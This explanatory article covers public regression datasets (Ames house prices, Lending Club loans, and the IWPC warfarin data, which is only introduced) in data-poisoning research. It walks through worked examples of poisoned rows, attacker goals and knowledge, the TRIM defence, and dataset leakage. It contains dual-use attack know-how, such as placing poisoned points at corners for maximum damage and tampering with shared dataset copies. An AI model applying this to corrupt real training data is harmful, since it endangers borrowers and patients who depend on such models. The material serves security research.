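# The House Prices, Lending Club and IWPC Warfarin Datasets in Data Poisoning Research

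## What a poisoning experiment on a regression dataset is

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters rows in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes errors. Many early demonstrations attacked classifiers, such as spam filters and malware detectors. Regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, have had less attention, although people use them to estimate loan risk and set drug doses.

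Research on poisoning regression models often uses three public datasets. The House Prices dataset records 1,460 house sales in Ames, Iowa, and the model predicts the sale price. The Lending Club dataset covers 887,383 loans made through a platform on which individuals lend to one another, and the model predicts the interest rate. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC), a group of research centres, assembled the third dataset, which describes about 5,700 patients on the anticlotting drug warfarin. The model predicts each patient's weekly dose.

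*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, brought the three tables together. It describes itself as the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression and of defences against them. It also claims to be the first to consider such attacks at all, which is too strong. Mei and Zhu had published an attack in 2015 that covers linear regression, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. A survey, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), also lists linear regression among the targets of attacks from that line of work. The 2018 paper added breadth by testing several attacks and defences on four kinds of linear model and three realistic tables. Later papers built on it directly. *With Great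 Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), for instance, takes all three tables from the files that the 2018 team put online.

### Linear regression and its error

A linear regression model multiplies each feature of a row (a house's floor area, a patient's age) by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Training means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In the 2018 set-up every feature and every response variable (the number to predict) first goes through a rescaling, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The training algorithm then picks the $w$ and $b$ that make this loss as small as possible over the $n$ training rows:

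$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The first term is the mean squared error, or MSE. Because each error is squared, an error of 0.4 adds sixteen times as much to the MSE as an error of 0.1. Poisoning exploits the fitted line's resulting tendency to make many small errors in order to avoid one large one.

The second term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, which is a danger when a table has hundreds of columns and only a few hundred training rows. Jagielski and colleagues test four versions. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values, and the elastic net mixes the ridge and LASSO penalties.

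In general, ridge makes weights smaller, while LASSO can also remove a feature from the model by setting its weight to 0. For example, take five points on the line $y = x$, at $x$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ordinary least squares recovers the line exactly, with a slope of 1. With $\lambda$ = 0.25, which is far too strong for data this clean, ridge shrinks the slope to 0.5. LASSO at the same setting shrinks it to 0 and predicts 0.5 for every $x$.

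A model's error on the rows it learned from does not reliably predict its error on new ones, so experimenters split the table. The 2018 team used a third of the rows for training, a third for validation and a third for testing, and averaged the results over five runs. Experimenters fit the model to the training rows, use the validation rows to make choices such as the value of $\lambda$, and keep the test rows for the final score. In a poisoning experiment, they add poison only to the training rows. The test rows remain genuine, so the test MSE measures how badly the poisoned model predicts real records.

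The experimenter compares that test MSE with the MSE of the clean model, which is trained on the same data without the poisoned rows. The 2018 paper defines an attack's success as the difference between the two, but it reports its headline results as ratios, such as an MSE 155.7 times that of the original model. When the clean model's error is close to 0, even a small increase produces a large ratio. For the five points above, where the clean error is 0, any increase would make the ratio infinite.

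### One poisoned row

Now add a sixth row to the five, at $x$ = 1 and $y$ = 0, and fit ordinary least squares again. The line moves from $y = x$ to $y = 0.125 + 0.5x$. Its errors on the five genuine points are these:

| $x$ | True $y$ | Prediction after poisoning | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.016 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
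| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.141 |

The MSE on the clean points has gone from 0 to 0.047. (With so few points the example has no separate test rows, and the five clean ones stand in for them.)

The line moves, even though five of the six points lie exactly on $y = x$, because the poisoned row counts in the loss like any other. The line $y = x$ misses the poisoned point by 1, so its squared errors over all six rows add up to 1. The new line's squared errors add up to 0.625, so it fits the supplied data better.

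The damage depends heavily on where the poisoned row is placed. At (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0), the same row lowers the whole line by 0.083 without changing its slope, and the clean MSE rises to only 0.007, about a seventh as much. The point at (1, 0) does more harm because it lies further from the true line and sits at the end of the range of $x$, where a point can tilt the fit most. In this example, no position with both coordinates between 0 and 1 does more damage than (1, 0) or its mirror image (0, 1). Jagielski and colleagues also observe that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the permitted range, and one of their attacks uses this observation.

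Finding the worst position is the attacker's problem in general, and the 2018 paper writes it as one optimisation nested inside another (a "bilevel" problem):

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta_p^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_p^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned rows, and $\theta$ stands for $w$ and $b$ together. The inner problem is ordinary training on both the clean and the poisoned rows. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximize the trained model's error $W$ on some set $D'$ that contains no poisoned rows. The problem is hard because the inner solution changes each time the attacker moves a poisoned row. The attacker can solve it with a little algebra when there is one feature and one poisoned row, but hundreds of features and dozens of poisoned rows require an iterative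 search, which may not find the true worst case.

The poisoned point in the example is also rather conspicuous. Even the line fitted with that point included misses it by 0.625, a larger error than for any genuine point. TRIM, the defence proposed in the 2018 paper, relies on errors of this kind.

### Counting the poison

Papers state the amount of poison in two ways that are easy to confuse. With $n$ clean training rows and $p$ poisoned ones, the poison ratio is $p/n$, which the 2018 paper writes as $\alpha$. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all the training rows, $p/(n+p)$. The second follows from the first:

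$$\frac{p}{n+p} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

A ratio of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a rate of 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. In the six-point example, the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2, and the rate is 1/6, or about 16.7 percent.

Jagielski and colleagues misprint this formula in both the preprint and the conference version. They give the poisoning rate as $n/N$, where $N = n + p$, but that is the share of clean rows, and they mean $p/N$. At a ratio of 0.25, the printed expression gives 80 percent. The right-hand side, $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, is correct, so the intention is clear enough.

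The paper varies the "poisoning rate" from 4 to 20 percent when it reports attacks, but it labels defence results with values such as $\alpha$ = 20%, and it defines $\alpha$ as a ratio, which is a different amount. A third of 1,400 rows, the sample size in the attack experiments, is about 467. For that many rows, a ratio of 20 percent means 93 poisoned rows, and a rate of 20 percent means 117. Anyone reproducing a figure would need to check the published code to see which of the two it uses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define their fraction of poisoned points as a rate, so their 20 percent is the larger amount.

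The 2018 paper stops at 20 percent poison, arguing that an attacker can usually control only a small part of the data, such as the entries from a few participants in a crowdsourcing project. It adds that learning an accurate model from data with more poison may be impossible. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues disagree about what is realistic. They argue that much training data comes from sensors and similar devices, that a few suppliers make most of them, and that an attacker who can break into one can break into many with almost no extra effort.

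That seems right for sensor networks, but house sales and loan records do not come from identical devices, and the warfarin table came from people. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) provides a more useful basis for judging poisoning rates in the warfarin data. The consortium had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7 percent of the data on average. Adding 2 percent of poison, roughly the share of one contributor, raised the typical error of the dose models in that experiment by 29 percent. A rate of 20 percent would require about a dozen average contributors to act together, which is much less plausible.

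### What the attacker wants and knows

The 2018 paper distinguishes two goals. An availability attack raises the error on predictions in general until the model is useless. An integrity attack, which other authors call a targeted attack, causes particular wrong predictions and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, corrupting dose predictions for warfarin patients in general is an availability attack, while trying to get one particular patient the wrong dose is an integrity attack. In the nested formula, only $D'$ differs between the two attacks. It is a general sample of clean rows for an availability attack and the chosen victims for an integrity attack.

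Jagielski and colleagues study only availability attacks and leave the others to future work. Later research has studied backdoor attacks, which are related to targeted attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to any record whose prediction he wants to control. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes such an attack on linear regression that needs only one poisoned row. The attacker adjusts the strength of the pattern until the model returns the number he wants. According to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025), a backdoor requires control over the records the model sees in use as well as over its training data. The attacker in the 2018 paper does not control the records the model sees in use.

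How useful MSE is for measuring an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues separate attacks that cause any kind of error from attacks that cause a specific kind, such as overestimates. Squaring removes the sign of an error, so a high MSE on the loan table might mean interest rates that are too high, too low or simply scattered. The difference would matter a great deal to a dishonest borrower, who wants a low rate. An attack that maximises MSE is closer to sabotage than to fraud. It is also hard to hide, because availability attacks usually show up in routine monitoring of a model's performance, according to NIST.

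An experimenter also has to specify what the attacker knows. In the 2018 paper, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A black-box attacker knows the features and the algorithm but doesn't have the training data. He can collect a substitute dataset, train his own model on it, design poisoned rows against that model and hope they also work on the real one.

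Readers from other areas of computer security may expect "black-box" to mean much less knowledge. NIST reserves the term for attackers who know little or nothing about the system, except perhaps its answers to queries. It calls an attack "gray-box" if the attacker has access to similar data and knows the features, as in the 2018 setting. The 2018 paper also uses "black-box" somewhat inconsistently. It says that its statistical attack, the faster and simpler of its new ones, needs only black-box access, which there means the ability to query the model, together with an estimate of the mean and covariance of the training data.

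"Limited knowledge" is also ambiguous. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use it both for that statistical attack and for their own attacker, who knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, and is unaware only of the defence. Their attacker would count as white-box under the 2018 definitions.

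## The House Prices data from Ames, Iowa

The smallest of the three tables comes from tax records that the assessor's office in Ames keeps to value the city's properties. In about 2011, a student group at Iowa State University was updating the office's valuation model. Dean De Cock, who taught regression at Truman State University, heard about the work on a visit and asked for the data because he wanted something new for his students' final project. The office gave him a spreadsheet of 3,970 sales from 2006 to 2010, with 113 variables.

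In *Ames, Iowa*, an article in the Journal of Statistics Education, De Cock (2011) explains how he reduced the data. He dropped variables that a layman could not interpret, mostly weights and adjustment factors from the city's own model. He also dropped sales of stand-alone garages, storage areas and similar properties, which had no living space or no lot. About 100 homes had sold more than once, and he kept only the latest sale of each.

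Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, turned the result into a practice competition called "House Prices: Advanced Regression Techniques". It opened on 30 August 2016 and has no end date, according to HeroX's *House Prices*, a copy of the competition page. Kaggle divided the sales into a training file with prices and a test file without them:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
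| Assessor's spreadsheet | 3,970 | 113 |
| De Cock's table | 2,930 | 82 (79 inputs, the price, two identifiers) |
| Kaggle training file | 1,460 | 81 (79 inputs, the price, a row number) |
| Kaggle test file | 1,459 | 80 (79 inputs, a row number) |

Kaggle's two files have 2,919 rows in total, 11 fewer than De Cock's table. Jagielski and colleagues used 1,460 houses in their 2018 poisoning study, the same number as in Kaggle's training file. They report 81 features, which appears to include the row number and the price as well as the 79 inputs.

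One of De Cock's identifiers is the parcel number, which anyone can enter on the assessor's website to see the property's record and a photograph. Kaggle's files leave it out, so someone checking whether a suspicious row describes a real house would need De Cock's version.

### What the columns hold

*Kaggle*, meesaan's worked analysis of the competition, prints row 444 of the training file, which describes a new one-storey townhouse in the Bloomington Heights neighbourhood. The house has 1,258 square feet of living space, an unfinished basement of the same size, two bedrooms and a garage for three cars. Its materials and finish are rated 7 out of 10. It sold for $172,500, and the sale condition is "Partial", which means the house was incomplete when the assessor last valued it.

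The 79 inputs fall into four kinds:

| Kind | Inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (categories without an order) | 23 | Neighbourhood, roof material, sale condition |
| Ordinal (categories with an order) | 23 | Kitchen quality, basement height, slope of the land |
| Discrete (counts and dates) | 14 | Bedrooms, garage capacity, year built |
| Continuous | 19 | Living area, lot area, porch area |

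De Cock counts 20 continuous variables because he includes the price.

Many columns depend on one another. In row 444, the first floor has 1,258 square feet and the second floor has none, so the living area must be 1,258. An attacker who sets every column separately, as the 2018 study allows, will rarely produce a house whose areas add up.

Most of the ordinal columns are quality grades, usually running from "Poor" to "Excellent". De Cock found that in a regression some lower grades seemed to raise the price and a fourth bathroom seemed to reduce it, probably because these columns overlap with others in the model. A clean model can therefore have unexpected weights like these, so they are weak evidence of poisoning on this table.

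The neighbourhood column has 28 possible values. De Cock explained about 80 percent of the variation in price with only the neighbourhood and total floor area, and 92 percent with a model of 36 variables. Some of the neighbourhood labels are odd, though. Tidy Modeling with R's *The Ames Housing Data*, a textbook chapter, maps the houses and finds ten homes labelled Crawford that are far from most of that neighbourhood. Some homes labelled Northridge are next to only Somerset homes.

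Sale condition records the circumstances of a sale, with codes for normal sales, partial sales, sales between family members, purchases of adjoining land, and "abnormal" sales such as foreclosures. De Cock's plots show abnormal sales at a discount and partial ones at a premium.

### Blanks and rare categories

The four blank cells in row 444 mean that the townhouse has no alley access, pool, fence or miscellaneous extra, not that measurements are missing. The official documentation, the Journal of Statistics Education's *AmesHousing.txt*, defines the code NA as the absence of the feature in fourteen columns, including five that describe the basement and four that describe the garage.

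Data-handling software often reads "NA" as a missing value, but here it means that the house lacks the feature, so the usual remedies for missing values badly distort the data. Deleting every row with a blank would leave only the houses, if any, that have a basement, a garage, a fireplace, a pool, a fence, an alley and an extra such as a shed. Filling the blanks with the most common recorded grade would record a pool for every house. The sensible treatment is to make "none" its own category. A processed version of the table for the R programming language, described in a manual from the R Project, resets missing basement grades for this reason.

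The year the garage was built is harder to handle because it is a number, and a house without a garage has no correct value. If the experimenter fills in 0 and rescales the column to run from 0 to 1, every garage built between 1950 and 2010 ends up in the top 3 percent of the range. Some columns without an NA code, such as the length of street frontage, also have blanks, and those values really are missing.

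Rare categories cause a different problem. The documentation has codes for a clay-tile roof, a tennis court and a house fit only for salvage, but few houses in Ames have any of these. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column (the 2018 study ends up with 275 columns), so some columns contain a 1 in only a few rows. If only one house belongs to a category, it has a two-in-three chance of falling outside the training third, in which case the model learns nothing about that category.

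If a poisoned row is the only training row in its category, ordinary least squares can set that category's weight to fit the row exactly. This leaves no error for a defence to detect, but the row then harms only predictions for other houses in the same category. Ridge and LASSO penalize the weight, so they do not fit the row exactly, and some of the damage spreads to houses in other categories.

### Sale prices and Kaggle's score

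Prices in the training file run from $34,900 to $755,000. The mean is $180,921, the standard deviation is $79,443 and the median is $163,000.

Most sale prices are near the bottom of this range. Three quarters of the houses sold for $214,000 or less, which is 0.25 when prices are scaled from 0 to 1, and 98 percent sold for less than about $395,000, which is 0.5. An attacker who can give a poisoned row any price in the range can therefore choose one in the upper half, where only about 2 percent of genuine prices are.

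The figures differ between copies of the table. A Machine Learning Mastery tutorial uses a version with 2,579 rows and a lowest price of $12,789. The highest price is the same, but the lower minimum moves a $163,000 house from 0.18 to 0.20 on the rescaled range. Two studies of "the Ames data" may therefore measure error in slightly different units.

Kaggle does not score entries on rescaled prices at all. It takes the logarithm of each predicted price $\hat{y}_i$ and each true price $y_i$, and computes the root mean squared error over the $m$ test houses:

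$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\log \hat{y}_i-\log y_i\big)^2}$$

The logarithm gives equal weight to errors of the same proportion. Predicting $110,000 for a $100,000 house adds the same error as predicting $440,000 for a $400,000 house, whereas in squared dollars the second error would count sixteen times as much. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical prediction about 16 percent too high or 14 percent too low. The public project *house prices xgboost* reports a score of 0.141.

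MSE on rescaled prices gives far more weight to expensive houses than Kaggle's measure does, so poisoning results reported in MSE are not comparable to Kaggle scores. Kaggle's measure can also fail on a badly poisoned model, because a linear model can predict a negative price, which has no logarithm.

De Cock's table contains the test prices, and anyone can find them by matching the houses on their other columns. The *house prices xgboost* project includes a solution file so that people can compute their score without submitting an entry. Kaggle forbids labelling the test houses by hand and awards no ranking points, because the data are public. An extremely low score in this competition is therefore weak evidence of a good model.

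The public answers are more of a help to poisoning research, because they nearly double the number of labelled houses. They also give the black-box attacker in the 2018 study a substitute dataset. If the target model was trained on Kaggle's 1,460 training houses, the attacker could download almost as many others from the same town and years.

### Genuine houses that resemble poison

De Cock points out five unusual houses and advises instructors to remove them by excluding every house with more than 4,000 square feet of living space. Three are partial sales whose recorded prices probably do not reflect market value. The other two are very large houses that sold for roughly what one would expect.

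A huge house with an unrepresentative price tilts a fitted line much as the poisoned row at (1, 0) did in the six-point example. TRIM, the 2018 defence, removes rows with large errors, whether they are malicious or just unusual. If a defence discards a fixed number of rows, each genuine house it discards can leave a poisoned row in the training data.

Losing the three partial sales probably matters little, but without the two correctly priced houses, a model has almost no examples from which to learn what a very large house costs.

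Genuine rows beyond these five cause the same difficulty. De Cock notes that prices vary more among expensive houses, so a linear model fitted in dollars will tend to make its largest errors there, even on untampered data. A defence that discards rows with large errors will therefore tend to discard expensive houses. Predicting the square root or logarithm of the price reduces this problem but changes the 2018 experiment. Foreclosures also produce genuine rows with surprisingly low prices.

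In the documentation, De Cock says he tells his students never to discard data just because they look unexpected, especially in research meant for a wider audience. However, he thinks it reasonable to remove foreclosures and family sales if the aim is to model typical sales. Someone running a poisoning experiment faces the same choice before adding poison, and should report what they did. Removing the five large houses first would make TRIM's task easier and might improve its score for reasons unrelated to the attack.

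### One town, five years and few rows

All the houses are in one small city, and one office graded them. The sales cover five years that included the American housing crash, and the most recent are now about sixteen years old. Testing an attack on this table therefore can't show whether it would work as well on sales from Chicago or from 2026.

The shortage of rows may affect the results more directly. De Cock recommends six to ten training rows per variable. The 2018 attack experiments train on about 467 houses with 275 columns, a ratio of only 1.7. The whole Kaggle training file would give a ratio of 5.3, and De Cock's full table would give 10.7 if none of it were kept for testing. At 1.7 rows per column, a model's weights are poorly determined even before an attack. Some of the damage that poisoning does on this table may therefore come from the small sample, and a larger table with the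 same columns might be harder to poison.

### Why Ames replaced Boston

De Cock objected to the older Boston Housing data mostly because of its age. The prices came from the 1970s. His 2011 article says only that he had contemplated adjusting them, but in *Ames Housing Data Set*, a later web page, he recalls often multiplying them by ten to make them look reasonable. The table was also small, with 506 rows and 14 variables. Each row describes a census tract, not a house, according to RDocumentation's *Housing data for 506 census tracts of Boston from the 1970 census*.

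The more serious objection concerns race. David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld published the data in 1978 in a study of how much households would pay for cleaner air. One of their variables, called B, depends on the proportion of Black residents, $B_k$:

$$B = 1000\,(B_k - 0.63)^2$$

The formula assumes that house values fall as the proportion rises towards 63 percent and then increase again. *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, by Fairlearn, a project that makes tools for assessing fairness, finds that Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no basis for the 63 percent threshold and no evidence for the curve. Users also cannot always recover the original proportion from B, because 53 and 73 percent both give a value of 10.

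One argument for keeping such a variable came up when someone asked the developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, to replace Boston with Ames. A reply in that discussion, scikit-learn's *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset* (2017), pointed out that a study of air pollution cannot rule out ethnic make-up as a confounder without measuring it. Fairlearn accepts that the column might make sense in an economic study of causes. But a model trained to predict prices will learn the discrimination in the data and repeat it, and most machine-learning researchers were using the table for prediction. That seems a good reason to reject the argument, at least for benchmarks.

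By October 2020 scikit-learn's developers had stopped using Boston in their examples and tests. In *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, they deprecate the loading function from version 1.0, schedule its removal for version 1.2 and suggest Ames or a California dataset instead. Ames has no column for race, although neighbourhood could still be a partial proxy for it.

The Boston data is still used to teach about bias. Fairlearn still distributes it, with a warning, as an example of racism in data, and CMU Statistics' *Boston Housing and fairness assessment* sets students an exercise on it, but both libraries strongly discourage using it as an ordinary benchmark.

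## The Lending Club loan data

The loan table has about 600 times as many rows as Kaggle's file of Ames houses, and its contents depend on the download date. It comes from Lending Club (legally LendingClub Corporation), a San Francisco company. According to one of its annual reports (*Form 10-K*), the company began in May 2007 as a Facebook application and opened its own website that August.

### How Lending Club worked

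Borrowers applied online for unsecured three- or five-year loans. Lending Club checked each applicant's identity and credit record. If the applicant qualified, the company gave the loan a grade from A (safest) to G (riskiest), set a fixed interest rate and listed the request on its website, where investors could each fund part of the loan.

WebBank, a bank in Utah, made all the loans, according to LendingClub's *Post Effective Amendment No. 4 Form S-1* (2014), a prospectus for investors. WebBank then passed each loan to Lending Club in exchange for the money that investors had committed. The investors therefore didn't lend directly to borrowers, though people usually describe the arrangement as individuals lending to one another. They received "Notes", securities on which Lending Club paid out whatever the borrower repaid, less a 1 percent service charge. If a borrower stopped paying, the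 investors in that loan took the loss.

Lending Club verified some borrowers' incomes and jobs. For the other loans, according to the prospectus, nobody obtained documents showing that the borrower could afford the payments. Some of the incomes in the dataset are therefore unverified figures that borrowers reported themselves.

### Why it published the loans, and why it stopped

Investors who take the losses want evidence about the borrowers. LendingMemo, a site about this kind of lending, explains that anyone worried about loan quality could open the raw file in a spreadsheet and check credit scores and default rates. LendingClub also used the data as advertising. An old page on its site offers the entire loan database for download and adds, "Try that at your favorite banking institution!" Some disclosure was also compulsory. The prospectus describes reports to the US securities regulator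 within two business days of each new listing, and at least weekly reports of the Notes sold, with their grades and rates.

Lending Club updated its loan files daily until April 2014, then quarterly as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Fintech Nexus' *Lending Club Had Their First Down Month Since Feb 2011*. In November 2014, it cut the download from 100 columns to 56 and replaced exact dates with months. Renton (2014), in *Lending Club Removes Data Fields from Loan History and the API*, also noticed that the "Policy Code 2" loans, which Lending Club did not offer to the public, had disappeared from the file without an announcement.

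Renton's sources told him that Lending Club made the cut to give small and large investors the same information and to avoid helping competitors. He doubted the first reason, since the company could have shown every column to everyone. deBanked's *Lending Club Narrowly Avoids Major Transparency Flop* reports that Lending Club later restored some data.

In its *Comments on "Supporting Responsible Innovation in the Federal Banking System"* (2016), LendingClub told a bank regulator that it posted the performance of every loan it had ever offered publicly. This excludes loans that the public never had a chance to fund.

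Lending Club sold its last new Notes on 27 December 2020 and retired the Notes platform four days later. It was preparing to become a bank by buying Radius Bank, and it says that offering Notes under a banking framework wasn't economically practical. Existing Notes continued to pay. The company still provides detailed loan data, with more than 100 fields per loan, but now describes this as a service for investors who buy loans on its electronic marketplace. Most researchers use copies that other people made earlier.

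### Which copy is which

The 2018 poisoning study cites a Kaggle page by W. Kan, accessed on 8 May 2017, and reports 887,383 loans and 75 columns. Lending Club had arranged 240,322 loans by the end of 2013 and had served more than a million borrowers by May 2016, so this copy of the data probably ends in about 2015. At least about 73 percent of its loans therefore date from after 2013.

Kan's page later held a different file. *Chapter 2 Dataset*, part of an online analysis of the loans, describes 2,260,668 loans made between June 2007 and December 2018, with 145 variables. It mentions that another study used 110 variables, and it concludes that the dataset has changed in ways nobody documented. A researcher who followed the 2018 citation then would have found a table two and a half times as long as the one in the experiment.

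A second Kaggle copy comes from a user who describes the work in *preprocess_lending_club_data*, under the username nateGeorge. His script downloads Lending Club's separate files and joins them. The public project *Lending Club Data Analysis* uses files that match this copy. They contain 2.3 million accepted loans with 151 columns and 27.6 million rejected applications with nine columns.

Research archives hold other versions of the data. *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024) is a cleaned table for predicting default. *lendingclub2016Q1-2020Q2* (Maloney, 2022) merges the quarterly files from the platform's last years. *Dataset from the US Peer-to-peer Lending Platform with Macroeconomic Variables* (Nigmonov, 2021) adds economic data for each state.

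| Copy | Loans | Columns | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan's Kaggle page, May 2017 | 887,383 | 75 | To about 2015 |
| Kan's Kaggle page, later file | 2,260,668 | 145 | 2007–2018 |
| nateGeorge's Kaggle copy | 2.3 million, plus 27.6 million rejected applications | 151 (9 for rejections) | 2007–2018 |
| *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* | 1,347,681 | 15 | 2007–2018 |
| Nigmonov | 2,703,430 | Loan, borrower and state data | 2008–2019 |
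| Maloney | Not stated | Not stated | 2016 to mid-2020 |

Anyone who only wants to try a method can use tidymodels' *Loan data*, which comes in a package for the R programming language and has 23 columns of data on 9,857 loans from early 2016.

The terms of use for the data are not entirely clear. *Datasets*, the documentation of a benchmark called TabularBench, lists its version of nateGeorge's copy as "CC0: Public Domain". But nateGeorge reports that Lending Club's own download page later acquired "a scary copyright notice", and that the company removed the rejected applications in 2019. A person who uploads someone else's file can't necessarily put it in the public domain. Training a model on a copy is probably uncontroversial, but a team planning to republish the rows should check who owns them.

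The best source for repeating the 2018 experiment is the processed file that the team put online, because the raw copies now differ in both rows and columns.

### Predicting the rate and predicting default

Jagielski and colleagues used the data to predict a loan's interest rate. Most other researchers use it to predict whether the borrower will repay, so their response variable has two values, "fully paid" and "charged off". "Charged off" means the lender has written the debt off as a loss, although it may still collect some of the money later.

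These tasks differ in what they predict as well as in the type of model. Whether a borrower will default is uncertain when the loan is made, whereas Lending Club set the interest rate itself, using a formula. A model that predicts the rate therefore reconstructs the company's own pricing, so Lending Club didn't need one.

A competitor might want a model trained on Lending Club's data. Renton says many start-ups told him they used data from Lending Club or its rival Prosper to help build their own credit scorecards. A new lender that learns to set interest rates from another lender's published loans is perhaps the most realistic victim of the 2018 attack.

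An attacker would have to take out loans on Lending Club to poison that lender's training data at the source. He could lie about his income but could not choose his interest rate, whereas the 2018 attacks allow him to set both. TabularBench is stricter and treats 19 columns that Lending Club controls as ones an attacker cannot alter. An attacker would have far more freedom if he tampered with a popular copy of the file, and the undocumented changes between copies suggest that users might not notice.

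### Columns that give away the interest rate

A column "leaks" if it contains information that would not be available when making a real prediction. Leakage makes a clean model look better than it is, which distorts any comparison with a poisoned model.

The sub-grade leaks the interest rate more than any other feature. Lending Club divided each of its seven letter grades into five sub-grades, from A1 to G5, and at any given time each of the 35 sub-grades had its own rate. With one-hot encoding, a linear model can give each sub-grade a weight equal to its rate, so the only remaining errors come from changes in the rates over time. The letter grades leak less, but *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) shows that they also track the rate closely, from the lowest rates at A to the highest at G.

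The monthly payment is a less obvious leak. For a loan of $P$ dollars with $k$ equal monthly payments and a monthly interest rate $r$, the payment is

$$M = \frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-k}}$$

Anyone who has the amount, the term and the payment can calculate the interest rate. For a $10,000 loan over 36 months, a payment of $332.14 means 12 percent a year and a payment of $361.52 means 18 percent. A linear model can't calculate the rate exactly, because the rate depends on the payment divided by the amount, but it can roughly approximate it by giving the two columns weights of opposite sign.

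The 2018 paper names the interest rate as the response variable in its loan data, but also lists it among the predictors. If the rate were a predictor, ordinary least squares could give it a weight of 1 and every other column a weight of 0, and would make no errors. But the paper reports that the clean model's error on this data is high, so the mistake is probably in the description rather than the experiment.

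It is harder to tell whether the grades remained, because the description does not name all 89 columns left after preprocessing. The predictors include state of residence, and Lending Club's borrowers in 2014 came from 44 jurisdictions (43 states and the District of Columbia). Loan purpose has 14 categories. If the team one-hot encoded both in full, they take up about 58 columns, which leaves 31 for everything else. In that case, the team must have dropped more than half of the original columns. The remaining space would fit one-hot columns for the seven letter grades, but not for the 35 sub-grades.

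The high clean error is also evidence that the sub-grade was not among the features, and weaker evidence that the letter grades were not. The header row of the loan file that accompanies the code in Jagielski's *manip-ml* would show whether they were included. Anyone reusing the file should check it for grade, monthly payment and interest received before training a model.

At least one predictor in the paper's list, the amount of principal the borrower has paid off, plainly doesn't belong there. That amount was zero when Lending Club set the interest rate, and the recorded value partly reflects how old the loan was when someone downloaded the file.

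### Columns that give away default

Lending Club's files record each loan's latest state rather than its state at the start. According to R Documentation's *Lending Club data*, they include the current loan status and latest payment information. Investors needed this information, but it adds many columns that reveal whether the borrower defaulted.

Lending Club collects a recovery only after charging off a loan, so any recovery above zero identifies a default with certainty. Total payments are nearly as revealing, because a borrower has defaulted if the loan has ended and he has paid back less than he borrowed. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) removes recoveries and total payments, along with outstanding principal, interest received and late fees.

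Credit scores require more care because the data include two kinds with similar names. The preprocessing code in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) contains both `fico_range_low`, a score from the time of the application, and `last_fico_range_high`, the most recent one. Only the most recent score leaks whether the borrower defaulted, because a default damages a borrower's credit score.

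Such mistakes seem to be common. TabularBench's developers found that many reworked versions of the table leaked the outcome, which made the prediction trivial, so they built their own version with 47 input columns.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the grade and the interest rate as inputs. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* calls both leaks, even though it finds they have the highest correlations with loan status. *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* leaves them out because they come from the company's risk assessment, which happens after the application. But *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* treats them as useful inputs for investors, who saw both before investing.

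Whether a model should use the loan grade depends on whose decision it supports. A lender deciding whether to accept an application doesn't have a grade yet, so including it would be leakage. An investor choosing among listed loans can already see the grade, and leaving it out would make the model needlessly worse. Payments and recoveries are leakage in both cases.

### The people and loans that are missing

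The main table contains only accepted loans, so most applicants do not appear in it. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used a copy of the data with more than 16 million rejected applications and 1.6 million accepted loans, an acceptance rate of about 9 percent. That copy had 150 columns for accepted loans but only nine for rejected applications.

The study trained one model to predict whether an application was accepted, using four features recorded for every applicant: debt-to-income ratio, length of employment, loan amount and loan purpose. A second model predicted default among accepted loans only, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

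The table covers only applicants whom Lending Club accepted, so a model can predict default well on it and still be badly wrong about rejected applicants, who were presumably riskier. Models that predict interest rates have the same limit, since rejected applicants have no rate. In a poisoning experiment, the test rows therefore measure damage only on the kind of borrower Lending Club accepted.

Default studies also exclude loans that haven't finished. In *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models*, removing them cut the original table by about 40 percent. The loss is uneven because, among loans made in the final year, only those that borrowers repaid early or defaulted on early have a known outcome, so borrowers who were paying on schedule are left out.

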